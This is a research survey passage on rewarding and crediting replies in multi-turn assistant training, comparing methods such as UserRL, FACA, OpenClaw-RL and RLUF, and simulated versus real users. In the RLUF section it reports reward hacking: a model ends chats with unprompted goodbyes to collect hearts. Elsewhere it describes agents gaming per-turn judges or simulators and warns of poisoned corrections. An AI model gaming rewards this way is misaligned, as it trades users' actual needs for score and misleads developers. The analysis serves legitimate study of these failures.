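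Human ratings are an important check because GPT-4o supplied both the training labels and the scores in these comparisons. People rated the combined method 5.89, compared with 5.41 for an earlier training method that gave no credit to single utterances. That gain of 0.48 is about half the 0.97 gain in GPT-4o's scores. Combining three kinds of credit added only 0.09 points in human ratings, compared with 0.60 in GPT-4o's.

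The researchers also found that different language models assign similar credit, with correlations above 0.7. That makes the labels reproducible, but the models could all make the same mistakes about what persuades people.

### Equal credit as a strong baseline

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates the method for scoring a whole conversation from the method for crediting each reply in it. Its eight simulated tasks include planning a trip, guessing what the user has in mind and changing the user's opinion. Replies earn rewards when they make progress. These rewards are gains, like the credits in the first example, so adding them up doesn't favour longer conversations.

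Using each reply's own reward as its credit made training collapse, because most replies earn nothing. In the guessing game, a question gets no reward even if it rules out half of the possibilities. Qian and colleagues therefore compared three other rules. Equal credit gives every reply in a conversation the same credit, as ordinary GRPO does. Reward-to-go gives each reply its discounted return. Exponential mapping rescales each reward to between 0.5 and 1, so a reply with no reward still gets 0.5.

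They scored the conversation with either the plain sum of the rewards or a discounted sum. If the discount is 0.9, a single reward of 1 counts as 0.9 when it arrives with the second reply and 0.59 when it arrives with the sixth. The plain sum is 1 in both cases. These are the average results over all eight tasks, three of which the models had not trained on:

| Credit for each reply | Conversation score | 4B model | 8B model |
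|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Discounted sum | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Exponential mapping | Discounted sum | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Reward-to-go | Discounted sum | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Equal | Plain sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |

Switching from the plain to the discounted sum raised the average by about 0.06 for both models. Replacing equal credit with a finer rule lowered it by between 0.01 and 0.04. The smallest of these differences could be due to chance, but the table contains no evidence that the finer rules are better.

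Qian and colleagues explain why these rules fall short. Exponential mapping gives an insightful question and an irrelevant one the same 0.5 if neither earns a reward. Reward-to-go favours replies just before a reward, although the decisive step may have come much earlier. The results are therefore evidence against simple formulas for credit rather than against credit for single replies. A developer who can't estimate credit well may do better to treat all replies equally and spend the effort on the conversation score. (The discounted sum isn't neutral, since it makes the assistant prefer quick progress, which may or may not be what users want.)

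### Steps that someone can check

Credit is easier to assign when a program can check an agent's intermediate steps, such as searches. No comparable test exists for whether a question helped a user explain what they wanted.

In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) extend their earlier two-turn search experiment to agents that can take up to four turns. They use a large language model to judge each turn and exact matching to check the final answer. With PPO, the agent answered an average of 44.7% of questions correctly across seven datasets when it received the rewards turn by turn, and 43.2% when it received only the outcome reward.

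When the same kinds of reward came all at once at the end, the figure was 42.9%. The total reward is the same, so the comparison would isolate the effect of placement if the rest of the training were also the same. It may not have been, because Wei and colleagues took the 42.9% from another team's paper.

The gain of 1.5 points is modest for a task with such clear intermediate steps. Some of it may come from better formatting, since answers in the wrong format can't earn credit on the test. Agents with turn-by-turn rewards used the required format 99.9% of the time, compared with 89.5% for agents rewarded only for the outcome.

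The two-turn experiment had shown a much larger benefit with GRPO. That version compares several alternatives at every turn and continues from each, so the number of rollouts grows exponentially with the number of turns. With eight alternatives and four turns, it would need $8^3 = 512$ rollouts per question. PPO avoids this growth by using a critic.

### When the bonus becomes the goal

Wei and colleagues also trained agents on each turn as if it were a separate task. With turn-by-turn rewards, these agents answered 29.3% of questions correctly, compared with 32.0% for an instruction-following model that had no such training. Their intermediate rewards were often high while their outcome rewards were low, because they had learned to score well with the judge of each turn at the expense of the final answer.

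A bonus can cause the same problem even when the assistant optimises the whole conversation. Suppose a developer wants more clarifying questions and adds a reward of 0.1 for each one. In the running example, asking one question leads to success 90% of the time, so the expected reward is $0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0$. If a second question annoys the user and lowers the chance of success to 85%, the expected reward still rises to $0.85 + 0.2 = 1.05$, so the assistant learns to ask two questions even though it then fails more users.

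*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour longer episodes, and that even a one-time bonus can change which behaviour is best. If the developer gives the 0.1 bonus only once, a second question earns nothing extra. But the assistant may still ask a needless question before telling a user what year the *Titanic* sank. If a direct answer succeeds 99% of the time and a question followed by an answer succeeds 95% of the time, asking first scores 1.05 on average with the bonus, while answering directly scores 0.99.

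*HarnessMDP* (2026) likewise includes a proposition that rewards for patterns of action can change which policy is best, and its experiments reward only the final result. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends turning a language model's ratings into potentials, so that bad ratings can't change which policy is best. It warns about systems such as Eureka and Text2Reward, which lack this protection because they use more general reward functions.

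The developer could turn the bonus for questions into a potential equal to 0.1 times the number of questions asked so far. Each question would then earn 0.1, and the total would be deducted at the end of the conversation. One question would be worth 0.9 and two would be worth 0.85, so the assistant would stop at one. This works only if each question's return includes the later deduction. Under myopic training, the whole deduction would fall on the last reply, and the questions would keep their bonuses.

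The potential may lead the assistant to try asking questions early in training, but it can't make a needless question worthwhile. A developer who values questions for their own sake has to include them in the outcome reward and decide how many failed conversations to accept in exchange for them.

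## What does the user's next message reveal about the reply before it?

A program can check whether an agent's search ran, but in conversation the closest equivalent is the user's next message. "No, I meant the other file" probably follows a bad reply, and "great, now translate it" probably follows a good one. Collecting these messages takes no extra work, and each one comes after a particular reply.

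Suppose that 20% of an assistant's replies are bad, and that users correct it after 60% of the bad replies and 10% of the good ones. Out of 100 replies, users correct 12 bad ones and 8 good ones. A corrected reply therefore has a 60% chance of being bad, up from 20%. An uncorrected reply still has a 10% chance of being bad.

Users may correct a good reply for several reasons. In the running example of the report, the assistant might wrongly assume that the short version is for executives. The user asks it to fix some dates, which it does, and only then notices the problem and writes "this is for engineers". The correction follows the reply that fixed the dates, but the assistant made the mistake one reply earlier. The user might also read a good one-page version and decide that two pages would be better.

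Approval can mislead too. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study were satisfied with false claims about televisions because they couldn't yet check them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that real users sometimes praised a model for answering a request it should have refused.

Even whether the user writes back is an ambiguous signal. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested several signals from the logs of a deployed chatbot. Of these, favouring messages that were likely to get any reply led to the most controversial messages, possibly because controversy provokes people into answering. Users who don't write back may be satisfied or may have given up.

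Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. In later turns, more than half of these messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. When two people labelled the same messages as positive, negative or no feedback, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.74. GPT-4o-mini did much worse, detecting only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

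Some systems estimate what caused a complaint. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026), the assistant looks up notes on the user's preferences before it replies, so a complaint could result from either the lookup or the writing. The system assigns 90% of the blame to the lookup if the assistant had found no relevant note, and 20% if it had found one. These percentages are guesses, but removing the adjustment made the learned preferences drift badly.

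### Turning reactions into credit

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines the user's reactions with the final outcome. Its method, FACA (feedback-aware credit assignment), trains a customer-service agent with a simulated customer played by the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With each message, the simulator writes a label, hidden from the agent, that describes what the customer is doing. FACA turns this label into a score for everything the agent wrote and did since the customer's previous message, including any database lookups.

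| Customer's reaction | Score |
|---|---|
| Confirms a proposed action | +1 |
| Ends the conversation with the goal met | +1 |
| Gives information that the agent asked for | +1 |
| Stays vague | 0 |
| No valid label | 0 |
| Asks for clarification | −1 |
| Challenges a proposed solution | −1 |
| Changes their mind | −1 |

As in GRPO, FACA generates a group of conversations from the same starting point. It compares the score for reply $q$ in conversation $k$, written $f_{k,q}$, with the scores for reply $q$ in the others:

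$$A^{\text{reaction}}_{k,q} = \frac{f_{k,q} - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}, \qquad A_{k,q} = A^{\text{outcome}}_k + 0.5\,A^{\text{reaction}}_{k,q}$$

The outcome advantage is the usual GRPO advantage. The reaction advantage is zero if all the scores are equal or only one conversation reaches reply $q$.

Suppose eight conversations all succeed. After the second reply, six customers confirm, which scores +1, and two ask what the agent meant, which scores −1. The mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the reaction advantages are +0.58 and −1.73. The outcome advantages are all zero, so after the reaction advantages are halved and added, the clear replies get +0.29 and the confusing ones −0.87. If only four of the eight conversations had succeeded, with the same reactions, a confusing reply in a successful conversation would get $1 - 0.87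 = 0.13$, and training would barely reinforce it.

In Zhao and colleagues' training runs, all conversations succeeded or all failed in 39.27% of groups with an 8-billion-parameter model and 31.04% with a 14-billion-parameter one. Outcome-only GRPO gets no training signal from these groups, while FACA still can if the reactions differ. Zhao and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove these groups caused the improvement. In most of them, every conversation failed, so FACA may partly have trained the models to get friendlier reactions without solving the problem.

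The reaction credit depends only on the next message, so a reply that misleads the customer into agreeing gets +1, and only the outcome can count against it. Zhao and colleagues chose the weight of 0.5 to keep the outcome dominant, and reactions made up about a third of the total size of the advantages. Unlike potential-based shaping, FACA's reaction credit can change which policy is best.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can encourage needless questions. If an assistant asks which *Titanic* a user means and the user answers, the question scores +1 even if it only wasted the user's time.

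### Large gains in Telecom

Zhao and colleagues compared FACA with a version of GRPO that used only the outcome but had the same starting model, simulator and training tasks. They trained each version three times at each size, using only τ-bench's airline and shop tasks. The tests came from three generations of the benchmark. These are the average success rates in percent:

| Test | 8B, outcome only | 8B, FACA | 14B, outcome only | 14B, FACA |
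|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline | 28.0 | 37.3 | 36.0 | 38.0 |
| τ-bench shop | 52.2 | 43.8 | 58.3 | 56.5 |
| τ² airline | 32.0 | 38.0 | 34.0 | 38.0 |
| τ² shop | 46.5 | 54.4 | 69.0 | 62.3 |
| τ² telecom | 30.7 | 41.2 | 26.3 | 83.6 |
| τ³ airline | 39.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.7 |
| τ³ shop | 50.0 | 53.5 | 64.6 | 65.5 |
| τ³ telecom | 29.8 | 53.5 | 50.6 | 82.7 |
| τ³ banking | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
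| **Average** | **34.7** | **40.6** | **42.5** | **52.7** |

FACA had the higher average in every matched pair of training runs, but most of the gain comes from the two Telecom tests. Without them, the average gain is 2.7 points for the smaller model and only 0.4 for the larger one. FACA did worse on the original shop tasks at both sizes, by 8.4 and 1.8 points, and at the larger size it also did 6.7 points worse on the τ² shop tasks.

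Zhao and colleagues suggest that customers' reactions are more informative in Telecom. The customer changes a setting on their phone, runs a speed test and reports the result, whereas an airline passenger can't see whether the agent applied the refund rules correctly. This explanation is incomplete because neither version was trained on Telecom, so customers' reports there can't have been used to assign credit. FACA must have learned something from the airline and shop customers that also helps in Telecom.

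FACA's agent may have learned to recover better when a tool call fails. In one evaluation of the larger models, it solved 73 τ² Telecom tasks that the outcome-only agent failed. In 68 of these, the outcome-only agent had reached the test's error limit. In one that Zhao and colleagues describe in detail, the outcome-only agent kept trying to use tools that only the customer could operate. FACA's agent made the same mistake twice, then let the customer use them. Better recovery from such errors could account for much of the gain in Telecom while helping little with shop tasks.

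FACA's gain was smaller outside the τ-bench family. On Pare-Bench, which tests whether an agent can offer help on a phone before the user asks, the smaller model solved 15 of 143 tasks with FACA, compared with 9 for its outcome-only version. The larger model solved 19, compared with 15.

### Moving or scrambling the reactions

Adding any varied signal to GRPO could conceivably help, for instance by giving the model something to learn from when all the outcomes are equal. Zhao and colleagues tested this with the smaller model by pairing reactions with the wrong replies, randomising the reactions' scores, or reversing the scores.

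| Reaction credit | Average over nine tests (%) | Average over the Telecom tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reply, weight 0.5 | 39.4 | 47.4 |
| Correct reply, weight 0.1 | 36.8 | 45.6 |
| None (outcome only) | 34.7 | 30.3 |
| Shifted by one reply | 33.9 | 29.4 |
| Randomised | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| Reversed | 15.1 | 17.1 |

Shifting the reactions by one reply removed the whole gain, which is good evidence that a reaction mostly concerns the reply just before it, at least with this simulator. But each row comes from only one training run, so the small differences between the shifted, randomised and outcome-only versions may be due to chance.

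### Labels that real users don't supply

The simulator has the customer's full goal when it labels a reaction. It is instructed to "confirm" when the agent proposes the right action and to "challenge" a wrong proposal. The labels therefore contain information about whether the agent was right, as well as how the customer sounded. The simulator also writes each label before the message, so the message is likely to match.

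Real users supply only the message, so a developer would have to infer the label from the text. GPT-4o-mini's results on real conversations suggest that labels inferred this way can be very inaccurate. A newer model might do better, but it would still have no access to a goal that the user hasn't mentioned. Zhao and colleagues leave both text-only labels and real users to future work.

The simulated customers also changed their minds in only about 2% of their reactions, and their instructions describe doing so as rare. If real users change their minds more often, more good replies will get an undeserved −1.

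### Predicting praise and complaints

A developer can also use reactions that nobody has written yet. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, ask how likely a user would be to praise a reply and how likely to complain about it. A language model stands in for the user and assigns a probability to each remark. For a reply $a$ to the dialogue $s$, the reward is

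$$r(s,a) = \text{average of } \log P(\text{praise} \mid s, a) \;-\; \text{average of } \log P(\text{complaint} \mid s, a).$$

The researchers wrote ten positive and ten negative remarks, such as "That makes perfect sense!" and "That makes no sense!", for each of three qualities: understanding, being engaging and following instructions. Some remarks are more common than others regardless of what the assistant wrote, but this doesn't affect the comparison between two replies, since the list is the same for both.

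Across eight sets of paired replies, the method with Llama-3-8B chose the preferred reply 66.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training the model on written feedback raised this to 71.0%. The untrained version's accuracy fell to 54.7% without the complaints and to 57.5% without the praise. On the seven sets that allow a fair comparison, the best version of follow-up likelihood averaged 72.2%, compared with 76.3% for ArmoRM, a conventional reward model trained on about a million labelled pairs.

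Zhang, Chong and colleagues then used the rewards to choose training pairs for DPO. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, this raised Llama's win rate from 28.7% to 33.2% but slightly lowered Qwen2-7B's, from 29.7% to 28.8%. With the version trained on feedback, both models reached about 34%.

This is still a per-message reward, so scoring a clarifying question requires predicting its effect, which is also difficult for human raters. The method doesn't need labelled preferences, but its scores are only as accurate as the language model's predictions of how users react.

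### Learning what the user wanted instead

Users who complain about a reply often also explain what the assistant should have done instead, as in "You should have checked the file first." A score of −1 records only the disapproval. OpenClaw-RL, a system that trains a personal assistant while people use it, learns from both the disapproval and the correction.

In *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a judge model reads each reply with the message that follows and scores the reply +1, 0 or −1. Each real message gets only one reply, so there is no group of replies to compare it with, and the score is used directly as the advantage. The judge is instructed to count every request for a change as negative, even though the user may just have changed their mind.

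If the message contains a useful correction, the judge also condenses it into a hint $h$ of one to three sentences. The assistant's own model then rereads its original reply with the hint in view. For each token $y_i$, the basic training signal is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid s, h, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid s, y_{<i})},$$

where $s$ is the original conversation and $y_{<i}$ is the reply up to that token. If the hint raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the signal is +0.69. If it lowers it from 0.4 to 0.2, the signal is −0.69. Training therefore moves the model toward what it would have written had it known about the correction. The full method makes this comparison for the four likeliest tokens at each position and limits extreme values.

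Wang and colleagues tested this on three simulated users, each with a preference that they didn't mention in their first message. A student wanted homework answers without bold text or numbered lists, a teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm phrases. The researchers counted how many conversations it took before the assistant's first reply met the preference three times in a row. The figures are averages over the three users and five trials:

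| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stores notes on the user) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stores notes on the user) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Training on hints alone was slow, partly because many messages contain no correction, but adding hints to the scores reduced the number of conversations needed by about four to six. When each user had their own model, however, storing notes worked as well as training. An earlier version used a different measure, on which the student's score rose from 0.17 to 0.76 after eight training steps with both signals, but only to 0.25 with either one alone, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*.

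These tests suit OpenClaw-RL because the simulated users complain until they get what they want, and their preferences are about style, which the assistant can change immediately. A user who repeatedly gave bad advice would train the assistant just as effectively, and Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections could poison the model.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison of probabilities without the judge. The model recalculates the probabilities of the words in the reply after seeing the user's actual next message. In the paper's example, a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains. Given the complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability.

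Training on about 14,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, raised the AlpacaEval scores of all four models tested, from 37.9 to 46.1 for Qwen3-4B and by between 0.9 and 2.6 points for the others. But Qwen3-4B's score on a set of hard maths and coding prompts fell slightly, from 9.0 to 7.8. Real users' messages can therefore improve a model without anyone labelling them, though these tests don't measure whether its conversations go better.

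Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results from WildChat and another set of real conversations. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had criticised, either using the criticism or working from the original request alone, and trained two small models on the rewrites. Using the criticism raised scores on MT-Bench's short questions in three of four comparisons and made almost no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, a set of longer requests from real users, it lowered them in all four. They suspect that the WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows these requests less closely.

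## Do these results hold with real users?

Most of the multi-turn policies described so far learned from simulated users, and many of the tests used them too. CollabLLM's study with 201 people suggests that such training can carry over to real users. Experiments by Suh and colleagues suggest that it may not carry over if the simulator is an ordinary language model playing the user.

### Why training needs simulated users

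Methods such as REFUEL, CollabLLM and GRPO compare different ways a conversation could continue, so they need several conversations from the same starting point. Qian and colleagues used 1,024 conversations per training step, eight from each of 128 starting points.

Collecting that many conversations from people would be slow and expensive. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid crowdworkers to have 909 conversations with assistants about maths problems and documents. These took more than 20 minutes each and cost about $10,000 in total, and there were too few of them for even one of those training steps.

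Unlike a simulator, a person also can't restart a conversation with no memory of the first attempt. If different people receive the competing replies, part of the difference in outcome comes from the people. Dou and colleagues had 34 pairs of participants who worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant. In 35% of the pairs, only one person reached the right answer. With random assignment, such differences average out over many pairs, but a GRPO group of eight rollouts would involve eight different people.

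### People and simulators on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench. They compared these people with 31 simulators on the same tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. GPT-4o, a common choice of simulator, wrote very differently from the people:

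| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give more details at once. A real customer might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulator supplies the full name, email address, order number and date. When something went wrong, people were more likely to accuse the agent, while simulators were more likely to politely suggest trying something else. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

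The counts of polite or accusatory language come from word lists applied to all messages, so they don't measure how people react to a particular mistake. The participants were also role-playing, with no trip or money of their own at stake, so real customers may be even less patient.

Simulated users don't always make the task easier than real users do. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The study used three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many times the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, from zero to five. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers on these tasks was therefore 50%, compared with 45.2% with Americans.

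Those averages look close because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks that always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on the tasks with 60% simulated success. Some of the first gap may be luck, since a task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. Luck explains the second gap less well, because 60% is already below GPT-4o's average of about 68% on all the shop tasks.

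Success also differed between groups of users, which the averages don't show. It was 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated rate of 50% was close to the first group's but about 11 points too high for the second. A developer who relied on the simulator wouldn't notice that the agent served some customers worse. Results also depend on which model plays the customer. On the full set of shop tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 in that role raised the same agent's success from 67.0% to 75.9%.

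People can also be more helpful than a simulator. Qian and colleagues tested their trained models on a game in which the model has to guess what the user is thinking of. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.61 when GPT-4o played the user and 0.78 when people did. GPT-4o mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and volunteered hints.

### A model trained to write like a user

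Training a language model as an assistant teaches it to write complete, orderly messages, which is a poor preparation for playing a user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, therefore trained a model on the user's side of about 344,000 conversations from WildChat. For each conversation, GPT-4o first wrote a general summary $g$ of what the user wanted. The model, UserLM-8b, then learned to predict each user message from the summary and the conversation so far:

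$$p_\phi(x_{t+1} \mid g, s_t, a_t)$$

The model estimates $P$, the unknown distribution of users' answers in the Markov decision process, except that it also receives the summary. The summary leaves out details because a model that receives all of them tends to repeat them. The model also learned to output an end marker where the real user had stopped writing.

UserLM-8b behaved more like a user than GPT-4o did in several tests. It kept to its original request 95% of the time when an assistant suggested a different topic, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. It also scored 64 out of 100 at predicting when real users had ended a conversation, while GPT-4o scored 1.

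Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants make worse simulators, but on limited evidence, which includes GPT-4o beating the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two of six measures. Zhou and colleagues tested many more models and found that general ability didn't reliably predict how closely a simulator matched people, although in OpenAI's GPT series the stronger models did match them better. A developer therefore can't choose a simulator by its rank as an assistant, whether high or low.

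When UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user in 65 maths and programming tasks, the score of the assistant, also GPT-4o, fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues describe the lower figure as more realistic, but they didn't have people attempt these tasks. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the required information, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added requirements that weren't in the task. These errors could account for part of the drop.

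The comparison on τ-bench supports this suspicion. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. UserLM-8b, which sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent, scored 62.0. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's trouble following complicated instructions, so a simulator that lowers an assistant's score isn't necessarily more realistic.

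Another approach is to describe a particular person to the simulator. Dou and colleagues gave GPT-4o a profile of each participant's knowledge, preferences and writing habits. The correlation between simulated and human ratings of the assistants rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. However, GPT-4o extracted each profile from the conversation the participant had already had. The result shows that a simulator can imitate a known user fairly well, which is easier than predicting a new one.

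### How a policy can exploit a simulator

Suppose a second clarifying question raises an assistant's chance of success from 90% to 94% if the user answers it. A simulated user always answers, so training reinforces the second question. If 10% of real users leave instead, success falls to $0.9 \times 94\% = 84.6\%$. The policy can't learn to avoid this loss in simulation, because no rollout contains a user who leaves.

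Other differences between simulated and real users create similar loopholes. If simulated customers always supply their order number, the policy gets no practice asking for it. If they respond mildly to mistakes and patiently help fix them, the policy gains little by checking before acting. If a language model also gives the final rating, the policy can learn to satisfy a lenient judge. GPT-5.1 rated the τ-bench agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale of only a few points.

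These are inferences from how simulators differ from people, since none of the τ-bench comparisons involved training a policy. The inferences are consistent with Suh and colleagues' result.

Better simulated users also wouldn't correct a flawed outcome reward. Zhou and colleagues asked people whether the agent had succeeded and compared their answers with τ-bench's automatic check. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Users can misjudge their own success, as the restaurant callers did, so neither measure is always right. But a policy that gets better at passing the check may not seem better to its users.

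### Chai's longer conversations in 2023

The alternative is to learn from people who already use a product. An early large-scale example is *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a study done with Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The study's chatbot used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is very weak by current standards.

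Each reply got an engagement label of 1 if the user sent at least $K$ more messages after it, and 0 otherwise. With $K = 2$ in a conversation of ten replies, the first eight get a 1 and the last two get a 0. A second kind of label was 0 if the user pressed the button to regenerate the reply, and a third was 1 only if the user continued and didn't press the button. A small reward model was trained to predict the label from the recent conversation and the reply. The chatbot then generated four candidates for each message and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This method selected among replies without changing the chatbot's parameters, so it wasn't reinforcement learning.

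In a thirty-day A/B test, Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned new users to one of the three reward models or to the chatbot without one. These are the relative changes compared with no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users who came back on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
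| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three labels, the one that lengthened conversations most brought back the fewest users. The return figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the first row is clearly lower than the third. People may keep writing to a chatbot for reasons that don't make them want to return.

This is strong evidence that labels from ordinary use can change what users do, at least in an entertainment app. It is weaker evidence about whether users were better off, and the authors had a commercial interest in engagement. A few numbers in the preprint are placeholders, though none from this test.

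### Meta's heart reactions

People who use the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, RLUF, that trains a classifier to predict this reaction from the reply and up to ten turns of conversation. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in the training data. Every other reply was labeled 0, whether the user disliked it or just didn't react.

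They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on three rewards: helpfulness with a weight of 0.7, safety with 0.3, and the predicted chance of a heart with 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and training moved it toward the best one. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts compared with weight 0 | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
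|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to 1,280. The model's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. Users often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. Under strong optimisation, the model started ending conversations unprompted. It answered one user's greeting by wishing them a wonderful day, and responded to a series of unclear messages with repeated farewells. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

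This is also a credit assignment error. A user may send a heart at the end to give thanks for the whole conversation, but the classifier credits it to the last reply. And because the reward covers only that reply, the policy is not penalized when a premature goodbye ends a conversation that might have earned a heart later.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with people coming back. Users who gave hearts at a rate 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. People who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often. Even if hearts caused people to return, the rate rose by only 0.028 percentage points in the A/B test, which would raise those odds by about 0.02% if the same relationship held.

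### Corrections as training pairs

Users who correct a reply often say what was wrong with it, which is more specific than a heart reaction. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) use such corrections from WildChat in a method called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). GPT-4o classified 26.5% of the user messages as further attempts at a request that included some feedback, such as a demand for more details.

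To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers discarded its replies and had Llama-3.1-8B write new ones. The same model then revised each criticised reply using the user's feedback. The researchers dropped revisions that a reward model scored below the original. In each remaining pair, DPO made the revision more likely and the original less likely. Each pair also included a short summary of the user's preferences, called a persona, drawn from their past conversations.

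There is a mismatch in this procedure, because the user was complaining about ChatGPT's reply. Llama's replacement may not have had the same fault.

A second version covers requests without feedback. The model writes 64 replies to each, a reward model scores them for how well they suit the persona, and DPO trains the model to prefer the best reply over the worst.

Jin and colleagues tested their method on stored conversations from 100 users. At each turn, the model wrote one reply, and OpenAI's o3 judged whether that user would prefer it to ChatGPT's original. Without a persona at test time, the starting model won 32.5% of comparisons and the model trained on corrections won 52.0%. A version that rewrote the same replies without seeing the feedback won 46.3%, so the corrections themselves account for about six points of the gain. The reward model's filter mattered more, since the method gained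 only about 2.5 points without it.

Ten people also compared replies at 50 turns each, and preferred the two RLHI models to the starting model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. They were judging replies to other people's requests. No user talked to the trained models, so the study shows that real corrections can improve single replies in stored conversations, and leaves open whether live conversations would go better. (A separate gain on reasoning tests came from simulated users who pointed out mistakes in maths solutions.)

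### Real users, short horizons

A signal from a real user isn't automatically an outcome reward. In all three projects, the score belongs to a single reply:

| Training signal | What the judge looks at | What gets the credit | How far ahead it extends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai: the user continues | Whether more messages follow | The reply | The next $K$ user messages |
| Chai: no request for another version | The user's response to the reply | The reply | The user's immediate reaction |
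| RLUF: a heart | The user's response to the reply | The reply | The user's immediate reaction |
| RLHI: corrections | The user's next message, then a reward model | The revised reply | One user message |
| RLHI: personas | A reward model reads the reply and the persona | The reply | Nothing after the reply |

Irvine and colleagues measured whether users returned after thirty days, but they used this outcome only to compare finished systems. Among the language-model assistants described here, those trained with real users were optimized only for short-term effects, and training for longer-term effects relied on simulated users. NJFun and the Cambridge restaurant guide did learn from whole calls with people, but they had narrow tasks and far fewer choices to learn.

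Delay is one reason for this divide. To measure thirty-day retention, a company has to keep the same chatbot running for the same users for thirty days. IterPO trains in four rounds with new conversations each time, so training it on thirty-day retention would take at least four months. Han and colleagues also warn that retention is much harder to predict from single replies than a heart is.

Missing ratings can also bias the results. Suppose that 80% of conversations succeed, and that 10% of satisfied users leave a rating but only 2% of dissatisfied ones do. The ratings then show a success rate of $0.08 / (0.08 + 0.004) \approx 95\%$. A policy could raise that figure further by making unhappy users leave sooner. The bias can also go the other way. In WildChat, 83% of user messages after the fifth turn retried an earlier request and gave feedback, perhaps because satisfied users had already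 left. A developer who trains on late messages learns mostly from conversations that went badly.

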